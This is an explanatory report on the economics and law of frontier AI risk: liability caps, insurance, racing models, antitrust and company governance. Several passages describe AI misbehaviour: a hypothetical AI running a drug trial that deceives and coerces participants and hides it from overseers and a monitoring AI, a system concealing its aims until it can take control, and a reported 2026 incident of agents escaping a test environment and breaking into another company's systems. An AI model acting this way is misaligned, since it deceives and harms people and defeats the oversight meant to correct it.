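The American nuclear industry faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required operators to buy that cover, added up to $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. Since 1975 the reactor owners have gradually taken over the government's share through a common pool, to which all of them must contribute if an accident at any plant exceeds its own insurance. The insurance and the pool now provide about $16 billion. (The government offers similar cover for rocket launches.)

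A cap on liability has the same effect as limited wealth, because even an operator that could afford to pay more ignores any harm above the cap. The government charged operators a fee for its promise to pay, but set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully.

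Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates depend on the probability of accidents that have never happened in the United States, which is also why the cover was hard to price.

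Even with the cap, nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal and gas plants, as Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Government inspectors replaced the pressure that the cap removed, and they could do so because engineers knew what a safe reactor required. (Weil adds that the rules became so strict that they almost stopped the industry from growing.) Nobody can yet write comparable safety rules for arbitrarily capable AI, so Weil thinks that capping AI companies' liability would remove one reason for care without replacing it.

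CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modelled on Price-Anderson because it fears that businesses will not adopt a technology they cannot insure. A backstop would work well to encourage adoption, and would also ensure that victims of a large disaster received some compensation. But it would reduce the danger only if companies had to pay for it according to the risk they create.

### Damages for near misses

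Weil proposes that courts make a company pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when its AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. The added payment would reflect the risk of the catastrophe that did not happen.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

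Those damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Courts also normally require proof of malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely provide here. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The constitutional limit would be harder to remove. Trout adds that juries' estimates of the danger would vary so much that an AI company might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research.

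The proposal also depends on near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten had a small accident that revealed the danger, the award in Weil's example would have to be $20 billion to deter companies equally well. A system that behaved perfectly until it was able to take control would never lead to a lawsuit. Weil accepts that the method fails if such warnings are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect either. Some AI safety researchers do expect warnings to be unlikely, because a capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to hide its aims.

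If everyone's death again counts as a loss of $8,200 trillion, a 0.2% chance of it would justify damages of $16.4 trillion. The trillion-dollar company could pay in full only if the risk had been below about one in 8,200. It would therefore be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, for the near miss too, though the threat of losing everything in court would still deter it much more than the present prospect of paying nothing.

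### A fee paid in advance

Under Trout's proposal, anyone training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk, whether or not an accident ever happened. Trout concedes that the government could not pay out after an extinction either. For that risk the fee is in effect a tax, which works because the company pays it before any extinction.

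To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including those at AI companies, about the probability of particular disasters. It would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn the most. In theory, an expert who believes most of the others are honest earns the most by being honest too. AI companies would still want to understate the danger, so Trout proposes recruiting mostly independent experts and perhaps ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee.

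Some of the money would go to safety research through a formula that rewards broad support. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions, with the government making up the difference. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A project with a single company contributing $4 million would get no public money. The formula therefore favours research that is useful to the whole industry but that no single company has enough reason to fund.

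Honest answers can still be wrong, however, and experts disagree enormously about the risk of extinction. The fee would depend heavily on which experts the government believed. It would be $82 billion for a training run with a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, and $82 trillion, effectively a ban, for one with a 1% chance.

A fee this large could also stop projects that are worth the risk. In the earlier illustration, humanity should accept the release if the risk is below about one in 820. A company that had to pay for the whole expected loss but received only 1% of the benefit would cancel the release if the risk were above about one in 82,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same concern about strict liability. Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits separately, with grants, prizes or tax credits, rather than let companies endanger people for free. That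 is right in principle, but the subsidy would have to be enormous, and officials would need to estimate AI's benefits as well as its risks.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if an AI company caused a disaster it could not pay for, the other AI companies would have to cover the excess, with riskier companies paying more. American states already do something similar with insurers, which contribute to a fund that pays the customers of any insurer that goes bankrupt.

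Suppose there are five AI companies worth $1 trillion each, and one of them is considering the $20 billion precautions. Together they could pay $5 trillion towards the $10 trillion disaster, so the precautions would save the group $25 billion. The company itself would save only $5 billion, but its four rivals would save $20 billion, which gives them a strong reason to press it to act, or even to help pay. Friedman hopes they would inspect each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

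A company might take less care if it knew that others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main remedy is to charge its rivals only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. Companies that can't pay for their accidents already leave the excess to the victims, who are much less able than rival companies to do anything about it.

Rivals may not be able to see enough to be useful inspectors, since AI companies guard their methods closely and foreign companies might be outside the scheme. Owners of nuclear reactors have shared liability since 1975, but they created an institute to inspect one another's plants only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Shared liability had apparently not been enough to prompt this, perhaps because each owner's share was then only $5 million per reactor. Five AI companies could no more pay for an extinction than one could, so the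 scheme gives them no additional reason to prevent it.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also forbid companies to release a powerful AI model without insurance. Weil suggests requiring more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A company could release its model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe, or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. Releasing a model to the public would then require the agreement of someone more cautious than an overconfident founder.

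Such requirements can be powerful. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse uninsured ships, and Iran's exports plummeted. Insurers have also made dangerous industries safer. Fire insurers founded the association that writes much of America's fire safety code, and car insurers paid for the crash tests that have shaped car design for decades.

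But insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the damage. It reduces harm overall only if insurers do enough to counteract this, for example by auditing customers, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases where it did and didn't. The failures include insurers that underpriced policies to win customers and insurers that encouraged customers to hide information. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent because, according to CSIS, it took about 20 years to mature and insurers never developed a way to verify what their customers were doing.

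Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that a broad insurance requirement would work badly. The article recommends one limited to catastrophic risks, which would push the few leading AI companies into a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would only be insuring itself. A joint insurer would know more about AI than any ordinary one, but its money would come largely from the companies it insured, so the industry still couldn't pay. Lawmakers would have to choose between requiring as much cover as insurers can provide, which is far too little, and requiring enough, which nobody could buy.

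### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

If forced to choose, Van der Merwe and colleagues would pick regulation over tort law. They want lawsuits to fill the gaps until good rules exist and to support those rules afterwards. Weil, replying to them, wants liability to come first and regulation to fill the gaps. Both sides accept that current tort law cannot deter the largest disasters.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many victims could never prove their case. Someone whose bank password is stolen may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, while AI changes every few months. A negligence rule may also discourage companies from investigating dangers, because their records could later help a plaintiff. And tort law leaves each company to judge its own risk, so it does little to restrain overconfident companies.

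Weil replies that legislatures could settle the rules in advance, so that companies would respond to the expectation of liability before any verdict. Compulsory insurance would counter overconfidence. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, and companies would have a reason to look for new safety methods. Regulators and negligence rules can usually demand only established ones. Weil also argues that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, but with less information, because they must do it before any system has failed.

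The last argument is weaker for extinction than for smaller disasters. A jury has to name a sum, but a regulator only needs to know whether a precaution is worth its cost. With $8,200 trillion at stake, $20 billion of precautions are worth buying if they lower the risk by at least one in 410,000, so a very rough estimate may be enough. The regulator must also know that the precautions work, and Weil's doubts about regulation are stronger on this point. For disasters that leave survivors, regulation and lawsuits can support each other, because courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. For extinction, lawsuits depend on a warning that may not come, whereas a rule or a fee can apply before anything goes wrong.

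### What the law requires now

Tort law applies to frontier AI companies in the United States, but courts have hardly begun to decide how. Courts have usually not treated software as a product, a classification that would expose its makers to stricter liability. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. States may also disagree about whether a company must pay when a criminal misuses its model, as they do about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. In the European Union, a directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 makes manufacturers strictly liable to people harmed by defective software, including AI.

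Some newer laws apply before any harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a decision about whether to spend $20 billion on precautions. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks from their most capable general-purpose models. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Neither law requires AI companies to carry insurance or set money aside for a disaster larger than they could pay for.

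## How competition makes careful companies go faster

A company that wants to take more care than the law requires still has to consider its competitors. If it spends an extra six months testing a new AI model while its rivals carry on, it loses customers to them. The delay also makes the world hardly any safer if one of those rivals releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

A company has two separate reasons to hurry. First, it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates (an externality), so it would neglect the danger to others even if it gained nothing by finishing first. Second, whichever company builds a very powerful AI first may win a prize that the others lose, such as a dominant share of the market. That prize would reward speed even if each company bore all the danger it created.

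Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this idea formally in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress. Three newer models differ on whether a greater danger would make companies slow down.

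### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each force contributes. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each decide what share of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on making their AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

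At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute and the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A company has to cut research a lot to slow down, because its compute keeps growing while it waits. Halving the research share to 25% delays the end by only about four months.

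The hazard has two sources. A capable model can cause a catastrophe at any time while it is in use, and each step to a stronger model adds danger because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer at that stage, exposed to the risk from the model in use.

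Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. When all three companies race, the value of a month is 8.3%.

For one of these companies, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of everything it stands to gain, with 0.25% coming from getting the money earlier and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize. If it waits a month, the cumulative hazard falls by only a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%, because the other two companies carry on. The two effects are about equal, so the company has no reason to slow down any further. Waiting would also make its rivals safer, but the company does not count that benefit.

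The calculation changes if a rule limits development for every competitor at once. One of the three will win the prize however fast they go, so they lose only the 0.25% by delaying a month. They should keep slowing down until another month of delay would gain them no more than that.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
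| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Without the race for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the prize stays but each company has to account for all the danger from its own research, it falls to 33%. The race and the companies' failure to account for all the danger make each other worse, so neither alone would make companies race at anything like full speed.

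One company can achieve little alone. If it adopts the common limit of 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. According to Gan's equations, the company would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in eighty.

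Suppose each company's expected profits are worth $100 billion while all three race. Under the common rule, they would be worth about $330 billion, mainly because the companies would be much more likely to survive. A company that adopted the limit alone would have expected profits of only about $79 billion. If all three promised to respect the limit but one kept racing at 50%, the cheat's expected profits would be about $470 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because all the companies would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by racing.

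### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members chose the numbers by judgment. Gan then assumed that companies spend 50% of their compute on research and calculated how important arriving first would have to be to make them spend that much. The model therefore cannot prove that companies race for a prize, because how fast they race is one of its assumptions.

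If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. Racing would still be much more dangerous than coordinating, but the prize would explain less than half of the difference on average, instead of about two-thirds. The method stops working if the chance at full speed is below about 12%, because no prize incentive would then make companies choose the 50% research share. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% is below that, but it isn't quite comparable because it doesn't assume that companies go at full speed.

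The argument for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If companies learned nothing from it, waiting would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. Racing companies would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

The common rule in the model maximises the companies' joint profits rather than society's welfare. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI and every loss that falls on people outside the companies. Humanity has far more to lose than the three companies do, but it also has more to gain from earlier cures. In Gan's main scenario, the danger seems to matter much more. Even if AI would have prevented every death during the extra 51 months, the delay would lead to about 260 million deaths, while a 69-percentage-point cut in the chance of everyone dying would save an average of 5.7 billion lives.

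Requiring more safety research without limiting speed helps less than one might expect. If every company had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing companies would raise research's share of their compute from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4.1%. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but no speed limit, so Gan expects the companies to keep racing.

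Gan also finds that if each company had to publish every discovery immediately, companies would slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule. No company could get ahead, so none would be rewarded for speed. In practice, companies publish late or keep some research private, and foreign competitors would also read the published results.

### When danger makes companies pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. In the model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, both companies risk losing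 all future profits.

Suppose safety research advances at half of full speed. A company moving at full speed increases its profits by 20% a year if its rival stands still, but by only 10% if its rival also moves at full speed. If both companies keep to the pace of safety research, each company's profits grow by 5% a year.

If racing carries a constant hazard of less than 5% a year, the companies race, because the extra growth is worth the danger. Above 5%, both would do better by keeping pace with safety research, and they can sustain this because each knows that the other will race if it does. But between 5% and 10%, they could also get stuck in a race, depending on what each expects of the other. A company that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up 10% a year in profit growth, so at a hazard of 7%, for example, slowing down alone isn't worthwhile. Above 10%, a permanent race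 is no longer stable, and the companies can keep to the safe pace out of self-interest alone.

Faster safety research and more patient investors also make restraint easier. But restraint requires the companies to start reasonably close to the safe level. If they are far beyond it, waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so they keep racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and a rival may not learn of it until the release. A company can use this delay to race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. Where both racing and restraint are possible, restraint survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting outsiders, such as the AI testing organisation METR, watch their internal progress.

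The two companies in this illustration would consider slowing down only at a very high annual risk. A 5% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 0.5% a year, a tenth of that level. Companies that care only about their own profits may therefore not slow down until the danger is far greater than humanity should accept. Companies that also care about other things would slow down earlier, and those that underestimate the danger would slow down later or not at all.

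### When danger makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleak conclusion about two players who are close to building an AI that would give its owner lasting dominance. The players are "sovereign agents", with the United States and China as the main example, but the same reasoning can apply to companies.

Suppose two companies can each launch an AI that costs $100 billion to launch and is worth $500 billion. There is a 90% chance that the AI is safe, in which case the first company to launch gets its whole value and the other gets nothing. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each company $10 trillion, whichever of them launched. The first to launch can expect to gain $450 billion from the chance of a safe AI, lose $1 trillion from the chance of a disaster and pay $100 billion in launch costs, for an average loss of $650 billion.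 The second can expect to lose $1 trillion. So both companies try to be first, even though they expect to lose money either way.

A player's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it launches first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. A player with a rival will race to launch whenever the AI is worth more than about $111 billion. Without a rival, it would launch only if the AI were worth more than $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a disaster cost ten times as much, this region would widen, because a player without a rival would wait for an AI worth $11 trillion, but a player in a race would still launch at $111 billion.

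Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger reason to go first. Suppose one of them believes its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. Letting the rival launch first would then mean a 5-point higher chance of a $10 trillion loss, which adds $500 billion to its expected loss. That is five times the cost of launching, so it would rather launch first even if its AI were worth nothing. A player that fears disaster more has a stronger reason to race, and if both players think they are the more careful one, both speed up. This fits the founders who started AI companies because they distrusted the existing ones.

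Tan's main remedy is for the players to share the AI's value. In the example, the second player would have to receive about 48% of it for both players to be as cautious as they should be. A large deposit that a company would lose if it launched without a safety certificate would also help, but the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to solve the whole problem.

### Why the models disagree

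The three models make different assumptions about what happens when one company stops. In Tan's model, its rival launches anyway with the same risk, so stopping makes nobody safer. In Gan's, stopping reduces the danger from one of three companies but not from the other two. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader poses a danger, so if it pauses, the danger is gone until its rival catches up, and the rival may then pause too.

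The models also differ in how much companies can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let companies adjust their speed at any time, so one company's restraint can encourage the other's. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so no company can reward or punish another. Greater danger still makes them slow down, because it makes each month of delay more valuable. Tan looks only at the last decision, whether to go first or second, and leaves out the possibility that neither player launches. In the example, both would prefer that outcome to losing $650 billion. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that restraint can last if the danger is large enough. They studied the choice before a race begins.

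For most of AI development, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies respond to each other seems more realistic, because AI companies watch their rivals closely and change their plans every few months. But their model is still a simplification, since there are more than two such companies and nobody can measure how advanced an AI current safety research can handle. Tan's model may better describe the end of the race, if a single launch would decide who dominates. Tan expects monitoring to calm the players while both are far from the finish, but to cause a sprint when one gets close. A monitoring scheme that works well in the early years could therefore fail near the end, when the danger is greatest.

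### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the most reckless companies can still be competent enough to stay in the race (*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*). Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and remained one of the world's largest carmakers, despite enormous settlements. This example shows that a company can cut corners for years and survive being caught, though not that cutting corners is usually profitable.

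Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add in response. Some of these frameworks allow a company to do less if its rivals do less. In its April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

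Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It went further than Google DeepMind in February 2026, when it removed the commitment to pause alone from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

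There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second company may prevent very little harm by holding back a similar one. But if every company measures its safeguards against those of the most careless competitor, all of them can end up only slightly more careful than that competitor.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a conditional promise could also do some good. In the model, each company's threat to race if the other does keeps both at a safe pace. For this to work, companies must also promise to slow down if their rivals do, and be able to check that their rivals have slowed down. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in mid-2026, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier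 AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Competition can also spread good practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could plausibly work for fairly inexpensive measures that attract staff, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company would lose its lead. Amodei writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, but he admits that it also speeds up the whole field.

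Companies sometimes slow down on their own after a shock. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no AI company had solved safety well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

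### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

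Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and would not slow down alone. This fits Gan's model, in which a company that slows down alone gives up its chance of the prize and achieves little. The evaluators are still useful because they could reveal secret racing, the problem Fudenberg and Koh identify.

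Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time. In September, OpenAI also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

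By November, Amodei was asking for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, along with speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Antitrust law

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

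This suspicion in competition law is reasonable. The common rule in Gan's model is the one a cartel would choose, because it maximises the companies' joint profits. But an ordinary cartel profits by charging customers more, while these companies would gain mainly by surviving. The rule would also leave more compute for customers, though they would wait longer for better models. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

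The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can be sure its rivals will stop. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no AI company paused. A formal contract between the companies would give more assurance but carry the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order a pause when one failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still stop another company's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause believable, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

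Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently because the danger is much greater and falls on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

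Soon after Amodei's proposal, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, accusing them of publicly agreeing to slow down (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the suit shows that even talking about a common rule carries some legal risk.

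AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

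Even without a broad exemption, the antitrust agencies could announce that they will judge genuine safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare suggested. That would protect shared testing more than it would protect a joint pause, and it would not stop private lawsuits. Felstead prefers a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified levels of ability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also be harder to abandon than a promise, but American law cannot bind every competitor.

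### Foreign rivals

Suppose two of the three companies in Gan's model adopt the common limit, but the third is abroad and keeps spending 50% of its compute on research. In Gan's equations, the chance of catastrophe is then about 40%, which is much lower than 75% but much higher than the 6% under a rule that binds all three. The foreign company would also have about a 96% chance of winning the prize.

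In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects to Amodei's plan for this reason. Amodei himself says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he wants to slow down without stopping. A modest delay might preserve the lead, but it would achieve less than a longer one. In Gan's model, a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

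The example exaggerates the danger from abroad if the foreign company has fewer chips or depends on American research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. It suggests starting with American rules and expanding them into an international agreement later.

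The case for an American rule therefore depends on how quickly Chinese developers could advance without a leader to follow. If they would stall, the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead. But if they would soon catch up, a long delay would require their agreement and a way to check that they kept to it. A foreign government would have the same reasons to cheat as a company, and might be better able to hide it.

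## Who inside a company can put safety above profit

Until a law limits every company, each decides for itself when a product is safe enough to sell. Suppose an AI company has built a model that customers are waiting for, but tests suggest it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Six more months of work would make the model safer but cost the company a tenth of its annual revenue.

For Anthropic, that would be roughly $6.7 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. If costs stayed the same, losing a tenth of the revenue would eliminate about nine-tenths of the operating profit. But investors now value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, and a one-time loss of $6.7 billion is less than half a percent of that. They would mind much more if customers switched permanently to a competitor.

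### The people who could order a delay

A chief executive can usually order a delay without asking anyone, but their pay gives them a reason not to. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million from Anthropic in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. He and his co-founders have promised 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. This weakens the personal motive, although people who plan to give money away may still want more to give.

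Directors can overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one. But most have other jobs and know mainly what the executives tell them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter.

Shareholders who dislike a delay can vote for new directors, unless the founders hold shares with extra votes. Such shares protect founders from investor pressure, whether the investors want them to move faster or be more careful. Employees have no vote as employees, but a company can't build or sell its models without them.

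OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, divide these powers differently:

| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | Who could impose a delay on an unwilling chief executive | Who could cancel a delay the chief executive wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The directors or the foundation's safety committee | The directors |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members have no financial stake | The directors | The directors |
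| SpaceX | Elon Musk, who is also chief executive | Nobody, in practice | Nobody, in practice |

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are for-profit companies registered in Delaware as public benefit corporations, a type of company the state introduced in 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

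Being a public benefit corporation makes little difference to a six-month delay, because directors of an ordinary company could also justify one as a way to protect its reputation. It matters more when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down. If an AI company is a public benefit corporation, its directors could likewise refuse to sell to a buyer who planned to abandon its safety work.

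The law permits directors to put the public first but rarely requires it. Delaware courts defer to directors on this much as they do on other business decisions. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, so someone whom the company's next model might kill could not bring this kind of lawsuit without owning shares. Those who sue need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

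The people who can sue therefore tend to be those who would profit from an early release. They would also have trouble proving their case, because a company can argue either that a delay serves humanity by preventing an accident or that a quick release does so by keeping a careful company ahead of careless ones. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

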